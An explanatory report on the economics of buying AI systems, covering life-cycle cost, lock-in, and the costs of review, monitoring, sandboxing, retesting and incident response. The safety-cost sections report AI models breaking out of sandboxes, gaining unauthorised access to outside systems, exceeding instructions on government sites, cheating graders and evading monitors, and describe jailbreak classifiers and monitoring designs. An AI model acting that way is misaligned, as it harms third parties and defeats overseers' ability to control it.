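# How low purchase prices can lock AI buyers into systems that are costly to run safely

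## What does a buyer of AI pay for, and when?

The price of an AI system is what the supplier charges at the point of sale. Its full cost also includes running the system, supervising it, protecting it against attack, dealing with its failures and eventually replacing it, and many of these expenses come after the contract is signed. Governments, companies and AI laboratories all face this gap between price and cost when they buy frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) or safety infrastructure (the equipment, software and facilities that keep an AI system secure, monitored and contained). The offer with the lower price can cost more over the years it is in use, and by then the buyer may find it expensive to switch, which economists call lock-in.

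Public bodies are buying more AI. The UK awarded 521 public contracts for AI worth £1.17 billion in 2025, twice the previous year's spending, and US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024, according to *Is your government ready to buy AI?* by the non-profit Open Contracting Partnership. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 federal purchases in depth, ranging from office chatbots to facial comparison at airports and software that looks for disaster damage in aerial images. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that most of the contracts were for services, not products. Buyers of a service spread their payments over years instead of paying at the start, as they would for a product.

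Companies buy subscriptions, metered access to models, and ordinary business software with AI features. Some now use AI to write their own software instead. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that firms that write their own software keep control of their code and data, and that although they come to depend on a supplier of AI infrastructure, this dependence is easier to undo than dependence on a software vendor.

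AI laboratories sell to the other two groups and are large buyers themselves. Their biggest purchase is computing. Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years and Amazon Web Services $100 billion over a decade (Semafor, *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips*, 2026). Laboratories also buy security for their data centres and models, and they buy environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a website or a code repository, where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report contracts worth six to seven figures a quarter. Laboratories use environments mainly for training but also for testing.

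### Adding up the costs

Acquisition cost is what a buyer pays to obtain a system and put it into service. Running cost is what the buyer pays each year to use the system, including fees, staff and computing. Safety cost is the part of running cost spent on oversight, monitoring, testing, security and incident response. Switching cost is the money, time and disruption involved in moving to another supplier or design. Life-cycle cost is the sum of acquisition, running, expected incident and exit costs over the period of use, with later sums discounted.

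Written out, with a separate term for safety:

Life-cycle cost = P + Σ (Oₜ + Sₜ + qₜ × Dₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ + X / (1 + r)ᵀ

P is the acquisition cost. The sum runs over the years t from 1 to T, where T is the number of years the buyer keeps the system. O is the running cost excluding safety, and S is the safety cost. q is the chance of an incident in a given year, and D is the damage if it happens, so a 2% chance of losing 10 million counts as 200,000 a year. X is the cost of leaving at the end, such as moving data out, retraining staff and disposing of equipment. The discount rate r reduces the value of later payments relative to one due today. At 5%, a million due in a year counts as about 952,000.

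The idea is old in public purchasing. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.101 Definitions* (2026) defines life-cycle cost as the total cost to the government of acquiring, operating, supporting and, where applicable, disposing of what it buys. Under GAO's guidance, *Including All Costs in a Life Cycle Cost Estimate*, cost estimators should count every cost from a programme's inception to its disposal and justify any they leave out, because omissions make the total too low.

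Some cost measures are designed for AI. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) includes a "levelized cost", which adds capital spending to discounted yearly operating costs and divides the total by the number of valid outputs. A buyer can use it to compare a vendor's metered service with running a model on its own machines. But it leaves out the costs of incidents and of leaving the system, both of which can make a system with a low purchase price expensive.

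Maintaining an AI model can eventually cost as much as developing it. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025), a framework for measuring companies' returns on AI, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that firms should budget 15 to 25% of the initial development cost each year for maintenance. Over five years, this adds up to 75 to 125% of that initial cost, before discounting. The framework also lists compliance audits, security testing and higher insurance premiums as operating costs.

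### Two invented systems

In this invented example, a buyer must choose between two systems that do the same work. System A costs 1 million to acquire and 5 million a year to run, including the cost of safety. System B costs 6 million to acquire and 3 million a year to run. The comparison leaves out incident and exit costs for now and uses a 5% discount rate, with yearly bills due at the end of each year.

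| Years of use | Total for A (millions) | Total for B (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 19.0 |

B costs 5 million more at the start and saves 2 million a year. The savings exceed the extra cost after about 2.7 years, so B is the better buy only for someone who will keep it longer than that. A high discount rate can also reverse the choice. Above about 29%, five yearly savings of 2 million are worth less today than the extra 5 million, so the buyer prefers A even over the full five years. Few organisations would state a rate that high, but one that must pay all of P from this year's budget may choose as if it used one.

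Exit cost can also undo B's advantage. If leaving B after five years cost about 4.7 million more than leaving A, the two totals would be equal. The option with the higher purchase price therefore does not always have the lower total cost.

AI buyers often face a trade-off between upfront and long-run costs. According to Nextgov's opinion article *Three ways agencies can prepare before AI costs skyrocket* (2025), federal agencies need more money and skill at the outset to run a model on their own computing infrastructure, while a closed model on subscription or pay-per-use costs less at first but may cost more to operate in the long run.

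### What a price quotation leaves out

A quotation normally covers the supplier's share of P and, for a service, the fees that make up part of O. It leaves out the buyer's own staff time, most of S, and all of q, D and X. The supplier isn't necessarily hiding anything, because those terms depend on how the buyer will use the system, what data it will connect and how closely it will watch the results, and the supplier may know none of that. Contracts can also be incomplete. *Coordination and Lock-In*, an economics survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), notes that when switching costs are high, buyer and seller in effect trade a stream of products or services over years, yet their contracts "often cover only the present".

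A buyer can act on a later cost when it appears in the offer. The US Army received proposals for targeting software in its planned XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licence fees for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the cost of the vehicles. Officials told GAO that the Army turned the proposal down and looked for a cheaper form of licence.

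Buyers more easily miss costs that are outside the offer. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's programme for shared AI infrastructure, told the same auditors that government buyers often consider only the cost of training a model and overlook the infrastructure that supports it afterwards. They warned that some agencies may end up with systems too expensive to sustain.

Under token-based pricing, the supplier charges by the amount of text a model reads and writes. This visible price can mislead buyers because it may cover only a small part of the total cost. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) estimates that a large system of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy, costs about €450,000 a year. Model usage, the item a token price covers, accounts for about €30,000, or 7%. Two full-time staff to govern the system cost €270,000, and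 a platform for logging, rule enforcement and simulated attacks costs €150,000. By the definitions above, nearly all of the remaining 93% is safety cost.

The paper assumed these prices and staffing levels, so the shares show what is possible rather than measured safety costs. They also depend on scale. If the system used ten times as much text and the other two items stayed the same, usage would rise to about 42% of the total. Usage's share would fall if the total included the cost of building and connecting the system, which the estimate omits, or the time of the people who supervise the agents' daily work, which it counts separately as a deduction from savings. In either case, a buyer comparing two token prices would be comparing the smaller part of the bill.

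Laboratories face the same problem when they buy training tasks. Barber and Denain heard that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. They cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company in the field, that a laboratory then spends around $2,400 on computing to train a model on each task. A cheap task of poor quality can waste the money spent on computing. It can also have a grader that the model learns to fool, scoring well without doing the work. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that resistance to this was the most important quality in a task.

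### Staying put: lock-in or satisfaction

Under the definition in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005), switching costs arise whenever a customer makes an investment specific to its current seller that it would have to repeat for a new one. With AI systems, this investment includes accumulated conversation history, tools configured for one supplier's model, and the credentials and access rules attached to them, all listed in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

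Lock-in occurs when such costs keep a buyer with an option it would not choose afresh. Suppose the buyer in the example chose system A and, after one year, still needs a system for four more. Staying with A would cost 17.7 million. Moving to B would cost 16.6 million plus the cost of leaving A. If leaving costs 2 million, the buyer stays. A newcomer with the same four-year need would choose B, because it would pay 18.7 million for A and 16.6 million for B, so the first buyer is locked in. If the first buyer needed only two more years, it would also stay, but it would not be locked in, because a newcomer with the same need would choose A too.

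Satisfied buyers and locked-in buyers look alike from outside, because neither group switches provider. This makes data on cloud computing, the rented computing on which much AI runs, hard to interpret. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year, according to the final decision in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025). That figure could reflect satisfaction, and customers told the CMA that providers offer quality and innovation. The evidence for lock-in is that providers charge fees for moving data out, services do not fit together across providers, and customers judge that the costs of moving outweigh the benefits. The CMA concluded that these barriers tie customers to a first choice that may not suit their later needs.

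Some buyers are more locked in than others. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites this case as proof that a large enough price gap outweighs the cost of switching.

High switching costs make it harder for a buyer to get safety faults fixed. In the economic model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a customer that cannot easily leave has less recourse when its monitoring finds a problem, so the vendor has less reason to fix it. The buyer therefore gets less for the S it pays each year.

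### Costs that fall on other people

When buyers work out what an AI system will cost, they count only the damage they will bear themselves, but many public uses of AI put other people at risk. In its purchasing rules, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget singles out "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect critical infrastructure or such things as a person's housing, credit, employment or safety. If a system bought under these rules wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the applicant suffers the loss, and the agency pays only if the error leads to an appeal, compensation or a fine.

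Leaving out losses to others can change which system looks cheaper. If the buyer needs A or B for only two years, A costs 10.3 million and B costs 11.6 million. In this example, A also has a 10% chance each year of an incident that does 10 million of damage, 1 million of it to the buyer and 9 million to others, while B has no such risk. Counting only the buyer's expected losses, A's cost rises to 10.5 million, which is still cheaper than B. Counting everyone's, A costs 12.2 million, and B is the better choice for society.

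Some published measures already add environmental costs to the sum. The *Unified Metric Architecture*, for example, has a version of total ownership cost that includes the costs of carbon emissions and water use. Harm from an AI system's mistakes is harder to add, because that requires estimating both q and D for people outside the contract.

### When the cheap purchase is the right one

Choosing a lower purchase price can make sense. System A is the better buy for anyone who expects to need it for two years, and AI systems are fairly often retired early. Of the 13 federal purchases that GAO examined, agencies had retired three by early 2026, one of them before it entered production. GAO did not choose the 13 as a representative sample, so the proportion is weak evidence about AI purchases in general, but an agency that had paid heavily up front for any of those three would have had few years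 to earn the money back. A senior official at the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, compared today's AI suppliers to the search engines of the early 2000s and advised against committing to one that could fade as AltaVista did.

Paying little at first can also make sense for a system the buyer expects to keep. The same agency chose usage-based pricing over licences for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal staff, because it expected most employees to use the platform lightly.

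A low price may be fair even if it is designed to capture the customer. Klemperer explains that in the simplest economic models, sellers compete so hard for new customers that the low opening price makes up for the high prices that follow, and the buyer pays the same total over the life cycle as they would without switching costs. In most of the fuller models, however, he says that switching costs raise sellers' profits. Limited laboratory evidence supports this result, but he found little convincing evidence from real markets.

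## What does it cost to run an AI system safely?

The safety cost of an AI system in use, S in the life-cycle formula, has five main parts: human review of its work, logging and monitoring, isolation from other systems, retesting after each model update, and incident response. A buyer can make a rough estimate of the yearly total:

S = a × N + b × U + F

The yearly cost of running an AI system safely is S = Na + Ub + F. N is the number of tasks the system does in a year, and a is the cost of reviewing and monitoring each one. U is the number of model updates in the year, and b is the cost of retesting after each. F is the cost of isolation and of staff on standby for incidents, which stays about the same however much the system is used. In a hypothetical example, a system does 100,000 tasks a year at €2 of checking each, its model is updated four times at €25,000 of retesting each, and F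 is €200,000, so S is €500,000. Tripling use would raise S to €900,000, while doubling the number of updates instead would raise it to €600,000.

Higher stakes raise a, b and F together. A hospital that lets a system change prescriptions will check more of its output, test it for longer and isolate it more strictly than an office that uses the same model to draft memos, even if both pay the supplier the same price.

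### Human review

The best measurements of review work come from software, where every change leaves a record. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

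Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% gain, though developers chose when to start, so the exact size is uncertain. Monthly spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

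Human review did not keep up as the company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. To keep human review at 89%, staff would have had to review about 30% more pull requests than they did.

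He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures don't capture undetected defects, security incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may have found a cheaper way to review changes, or it may have delayed part of the cost.

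The study covers a single company that was keen on AI and did not limit spending on tools, but other evidence also points to heavier review loads. In a survey of 239 people, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. AI reviewers may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up, although they said it helped with quality and speed.

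The evidence that people review AI-written code less often is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

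Buyers can miss this cost because it may not show up in their budgets. If an organisation triples its output with a cheap tool but doesn't add reviewers, its spending on review stays flat while the share of work it checks falls.

### Monitoring

The cost of monitoring also grows with use, because software has to check each exchange with the model, but better design can make each check much cheaper. Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules, became far cheaper within about a year. It uses classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of what is allowed, generated training examples from it, and used one classifier to screen what users type and another to screen what the model writes.

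The first version of constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block jailbreaks, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and each needless refusal wastes a user's time. But it cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026).

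*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which works in two stages. First, a linear probe, a very small detector, monitors every exchange as the model writes, using the model's internal activity. The second stage is a larger classifier, which takes more computing but does not need to run on every exchange. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of computing on traffic to its model Claude Opus 4.0, according to *Exstill*, and during a month of traffic to another model the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

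The two overhead figures come from different models and methods, so the ratio between them is only approximate. At least in Anthropic's own comparison, the saving did not come from weaker protection, since the new system had both the lowest overhead and the best resistance to attack. The total computing the classifiers need still grows with traffic, but with overhead at 1% instead of 23.7%, use would have to grow almost 24-fold to reach the original amount.

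Monitoring AI agents costs more. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its newest monitoring system adds overhead of roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, with wide variation between workloads. This system also works in stages. Small detectors check every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. These read the agent's reasoning and full sequence of actions, looking for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

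OpenAI monitors more activity when the stakes are higher. It requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks). In August, when OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might be capable of serious cyberattacks, it extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools inside the company. When it released Astra in September, it extended the rule to customers' use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than Sol did and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. A laboratory may therefore have to spend more to monitor a stronger model and still catch less.

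Customers bear part of the burden of safety checks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a customer's own software calls the model, the task stops and someone on the customer's staff has to deal with it.

Most buyers will still spend more on people than on computing for safety. In the earlier estimate for a large system of agents, model usage was about 7% of the total. The buyer's bill would therefore rise by less than 2%, even if the supplier passed on a 23.7% overhead in full. Cheaper classifiers matter most to the laboratories, which have far larger computing bills.

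### Isolation and retesting

Isolation means running a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the model can reach. Much of the expense is the engineering work to build the sandbox, and higher-stakes work needs a stricter one. OpenAI applies its strictest rules to Astra and to all work related to cyberattacks. In mid-August, many Astra workloads were still on hold because the company had not moved them to environments that met the new standard.

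Some safety costs recur with each use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test the hacking ability of the company's unreleased models to verify the sandbox's settings before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, and to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.

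The total cost of retesting grows with the number of updates, because a new model can fail in ways the old one did not. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI checked it against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and ran a new round of attacks with its latest tools. The list of old jailbreaks gets longer with every round, so the cost of each retest, b in the formula, tends to rise.

Developers also add tests after failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company then built new tests from those failures. Anthropic likewise says its pre-release checks gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour that its models showed in outside cyber tests. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including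 a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

A buyer that has tested a hosted model on its own data and procedures has to repeat those tests whenever the supplier changes the model, so frequent changes raise the buyer's testing costs.

### Incident response

Part of the cost of incident response is keeping staff ready to respond. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they should pause the activity. Somebody has to be on call for such a rule to work at night and at weekends, even in a year without incidents.

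An incident adds the cost of investigation and repair, which depends on how far the damage has spread. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing for the investigation, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The total cost, including staff time and delays, is unknown.

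### What late correction cost the laboratories in 2026

OpenAI already had safeguards that could have limited the July incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, but it had not applied them to the tests involved. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding agents, and its customers' versions had further protections. The company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

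At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment at an outside organisation had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic says it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defence. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident, but its testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

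Both companies stopped some of their work to strengthen their safeguards, and Anthropic had already done so earlier in the year. Neither has published the full financial cost, but both have reported what they stopped and for how long.

| Time in 2026 | Laboratory | Work stopped or lost | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training of Mythos Preview, after signs of cheating | Three days of training discarded |
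| April | Anthropic | Changes to the environments it uses for training | About a month |
| From April | Anthropic | Most new product features, with about 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Most teams finished by early summer |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Resumed by August 31 |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, with some still on hold on August 31 |
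| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | No end date given |

The move of the 150 engineers began in April, before the July incidents, as Fortune (2026) and Anthropic both make clear. News coverage can make it look like a response to those incidents, because Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions it together with the pauses that followed them. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its models had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing controls could not handle. If all 150 engineers spent two to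 three months on the work, it took 25 to 38 years of engineering time. Researchers also left their usual work for it, and the company gave up whatever its product teams would have built.

The April freeze corrected another backlog. Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty and put them back into use only after repairing them. In a later experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems more than it had before this training. The experiment helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees put resistance to cheating first.

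OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, its second pause in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. Such delays may therefore become a regular part of developing frontier models.

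No source shows that saving money caused any of these failures. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to its models' behaviour, gaps in its safeguards' coverage, previously unknown software flaws, and early warnings that it did not escalate. Anthropic blames weak operational security and its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments came from the speed of production, and the company does not mention wanting to save on checking. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which would also have saved computing, but it does not give that as a reason. The incidents are evidence of what late correction costs, but they cannot show that cheap purchasing leads to unsafe systems.

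The laboratories still had to pay for the safeguards they added late. OpenAI now has a monitoring overhead of roughly 20%, on top of what it calls "great cost and delays to frontier research". By waiting, it saved only the overhead for the months before July. Waiting would be the cheaper policy only if that saving exceeded the expected cost of an incident, including the investigation, delays and damage. Neither company has published enough figures to work this out, and a calculation from their accounts alone would omit what Hugging Face and the other victims spent on recovery.

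## Why do buyers favour the low purchase price?

Buyers may favour a low purchase price for several reasons. Officials may have to spend their budget before it expires, which leaves little time to work out later costs. One department may buy a system while another pays to run it. Small purchases and free tools often don't go through formal review. Buyers also know the purchase price but can only guess at later costs. If the system causes harm, some of it may fall on people outside the buyer's organisation.

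Only some of these reasons involve a mistake. A buyer that expects to leave soon or has little cash may be right to choose the low price, and a buyer that passes harm on to others may be acting in its own interest. Few studies cover AI purchases, so most of the measurements come from household appliances, cars and US government contracts.

### Do buyers undervalue later costs?

Economists have studied this question mainly through goods that use energy, because an efficient model often costs more to buy and less to run. *Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables* (Hausman, 1979) examined how American households made this trade-off when they bought room air conditioners. Hausman used electricity readings from 46 units to estimate running costs, and data on 65 purchases to see how buyers weighed those costs against the price. He then calculated the discount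 rate that would explain their choices.

Hausman's main estimate of buyers' discount rate was about 25% a year. At that rate, a saving of $100 a year for ten years is worth $357 on the day of purchase, compared with $772 at 5%. A household that thinks this way will turn down many efficient models that would save it money. The estimate fell to about 15% when Hausman allowed for the possibility that efficient models last longer. A comment on his article in the same journal reported rates between 45% and 300% for refrigerators.

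Later researchers studied cars. When petrol becomes more expensive, a car that uses a lot of it should lose value relative to an efficient one by the full extra fuel cost. Allcott and Wozny (2014) tested this in *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox* and concluded that buyers gave $1.00 of discounted future fuel cost the same weight as $0.76 of purchase price. In a 2011 draft, based on 86 million sales at dealers and auctions, they had put the figure at $0.72.

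Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2021), in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, found that buyers undervalued future fuel costs much more. In November 2012, Hyundai and Kia acknowledged that they had overstated the fuel economy of 13 models by one to six miles per gallon. The cars did not change, but new buyers could now see that they would cost more to run than previously stated. After the correction, the prices of these models fell by only 1.2%, or about $294, relative to those of other cars. Using a 4% discount rate, Gillingham and colleagues calculated that buyers gave a dollar of future fuel cost the same weight as 16 to 39 cents of purchase price.

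Other studies find that car buyers count fuel costs almost in full. One study of the European market found that buyers valued each dollar of fuel costs at 91 cents. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that some of these estimates are too high because the researchers divided the average change in price by the average change in fuel cost, which can mislead when cars differ. When they applied the same method to their own data, they got estimates as high as a dollar. But their own result also depends on assumptions about how far people drive and what they expect petrol to cost, and it covers buyers of only two brands. Many buyers probably undervalue later costs to some degree, but economists disagree about how much.

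### From households to organisations

These results may not apply to governments or companies. In Hausman's study, the discount rate fell from 89% for the poorest households to 5.1% for the richest, although those groups contained only six and three households. Poorer households have less money saved and less access to credit, so they have more reason to avoid a high price. Large organisations can usually borrow more cheaply than households and can employ people to compare costs. Hausman argued that a regulated electricity company should base its investments on its own cost of borrowing, not on its customers' discount rates.

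A family that buys an air conditioner normally pays both the purchase price and the electricity bill, but in an organisation the person who chooses a system may never see the cost of running it. Energy costs are also unusually easy to predict, because appliances and cars carry efficiency ratings and meters record electricity use. AI systems have no comparable label for safety costs. The household studies therefore show that buyers can undervalue even a familiar cost, but they don't show how much AI buyers undervalue the cost of running a system safely.

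Suppliers can take advantage of this habit. According to a blog post by his former research assistant on Econlib (2011), Hausman told a symposium that his finding led him to advise mobile phone companies to charge very little for phones and make up the loss through higher monthly rates. Some AI suppliers have likewise charged US agencies a dollar to start, though this does not prove that they plan to raise the price.

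### Spending deadlines

Officials who lose any money left at the end of the year have a reason to spend it, even on projects of little value. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this on US federal purchasing. Agencies must commit most of the money they control by 30 September or return it to the Treasury. In their model, an agency holds some money back in case new needs arise, then spends whatever remains as the deadline approaches, so spending jumps and the average quality of purchases falls.

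The data cover 14.6 million purchases worth $2.6 trillion between 2004 and 2009. Agencies spent 8.7% of this money in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Competitive tenders in that week were more likely to attract only one bid.

To find out whether the late purchases were worse, Liebman and Mahoney used the government's ratings of 686 large IT projects with planned spending of $130 billion. Each project's score, from 0 to 10, is the average of its ratings for cost, timeliness and an evaluation by the agency's chief information officer, or the officer's rating alone if that is lower.

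Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating. Projects in the bottom two of five rating bands received 48.7% of the money in last-week projects, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. A few very large projects with poor ratings account for much of that gap. When each project counts equally, the shares are 10.6% and 5.7%.

Late projects still had lower ratings, by a similar amount, when the economists compared projects from the same office, using the data available for about 40% of projects. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because the weakest purchasing offices leave their work until September. If it did, removing the deadline would only move the bad contracts to another month.

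The Department of Justice provides another test, because it can carry unspent IT money into the next year. Only 3.4% of its IT spending fell in the last week of the year, compared with 9.3% of its other spending. Its year-end IT projects did not have lower ratings, although there were few of them.

This is good evidence that deadlines lead to worse purchases, but not that they lead to cheap ones. An agency with money to use up has little reason to look for the lowest price. The lower ratings came from the information officers' evaluations, while the scores for cost and timeliness showed no clear difference. None of the scores measures the cost of running a system over its lifetime. A deadline may raise that cost by leaving officials less time to estimate it, but Liebman and Mahoney did not test this.

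### Separate budgets

When one manager pays to buy a system and another pays to run it, the first can save money at the second's expense. In the earlier invented example, choosing A instead of B saves the purchasing budget 5 million but costs the operating budget an extra 2 million a year. The purchasing manager meets a target, even though the organisation is worse off overall by the end of the third year.

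Budget rules can make it hard to fund an AI system's purchase and its supervision together. US agencies can generally use a year's money only for genuine needs of that year. Liebman and Mahoney give the example that an agency normally can't order petrol three days before the year ends for monthly delivery over the next year. But the rules can allow it to sign a contract for work that continues into the next year if the work can't sensibly be split up. As a result, year-end spending surged for construction, office equipment and IT, but hardly at all for fuel. An agency may therefore be able to use leftover money to build an AI system but not set any aside for the staff who will supervise it.

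Separate budgets can also push a buyer towards a higher purchase price. An agency with spare money at the end of its budget year might pay more for a system that is cheap to run, because next year's budget will then have less to cover. Separate budgets lead buyers to favour a low purchase price only when money for buying is scarcer than money for running the system.

There is little evidence on why AI buyers favour a low purchase price. The Open Contracting Partnership reports that technology and purchasing staff typically work separately and join the planning too late. The people who agree the price may therefore not hear about later costs. A proper test would compare similar organisations, some with a single budget for purchase and running costs and others with separate budgets.

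### Small purchases and free tools

The best evidence on how public bodies buy AI comes from interviews. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and the interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers grouped the answers into themes and compared them with the cities' purchasing handbooks and policies. They recruited participants through professional contacts and personal introductions, and the sample leans towards large cities, so the study can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

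In a formal tender, a city describes what it needs, scores competing proposals and negotiates a contract. The researchers found that cities often acquired AI in other ways. City employees could use a government purchasing card to buy anything below a certain price at their own discretion. Free services such as ChatGPT fell below that threshold, as did cheap subscriptions and tools donated by companies, foundations or universities. Cities also joined contracts that other governments had already signed, a practice known as piggybacking. One city paid $5 for a trial of generative AI.

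A city that buys through any of these routes can skip the stages at which it would normally ask about later costs. It accepts the supplier's standard terms when it makes a small purchase, and it often negotiates no terms of its own when it uses a piggyback contract. One IT leader told Johnson and colleagues that it was hard even to know about small purchases until after other employees had made them. The same person described an employee using a free transcription tool that did not properly obtain people's consent to collect their data. The tool could have exposed residents' information, and its supplier could have used that information to improve its models.

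Price thresholds are a reasonable way to control spending. In Liebman and Mahoney's data, 95% of federal contracts were worth less than $100,000, while contracts above $1 million accounted for 78% of the money. Fully reviewing every small purchase would cost a lot and save little. But one procurement director told the researchers that cities also use thresholds to decide which purchases are risky. Price is a poor measure of the risk from AI, since a free tool that handles confidential records can do more damage than an expensive one that sorts photographs of potholes. Some cities already allow for this, and one of the seven cities reviews anything that involves an outside company, including donations.

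Employees may choose cheap tools simply because of the price. Several said their cities had rejected AI systems for being too expensive. The interviews don't show whether employees also choose cheap tools to avoid review.

Federal data suggest that small deals are useful when time is short. On the last day of the year, offices on the West Coast have three more hours to spend their money than those on the East Coast. Liebman and Mahoney found a 75% increase in West Coast spending that day on contracts below $100,000, the level at which stricter oversight began, but no such increase for larger contracts. Officials may have been using the quickest route rather than trying to escape scrutiny.

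### A known price and uncertain later costs

A buyer knows the price before it signs, but may learn what supervision and mistakes cost only after people start using the system. The Open Contracting Partnership makes the same point about AI contracts generally. Cities in the interview study had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled AI system. After the system had caused harm, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

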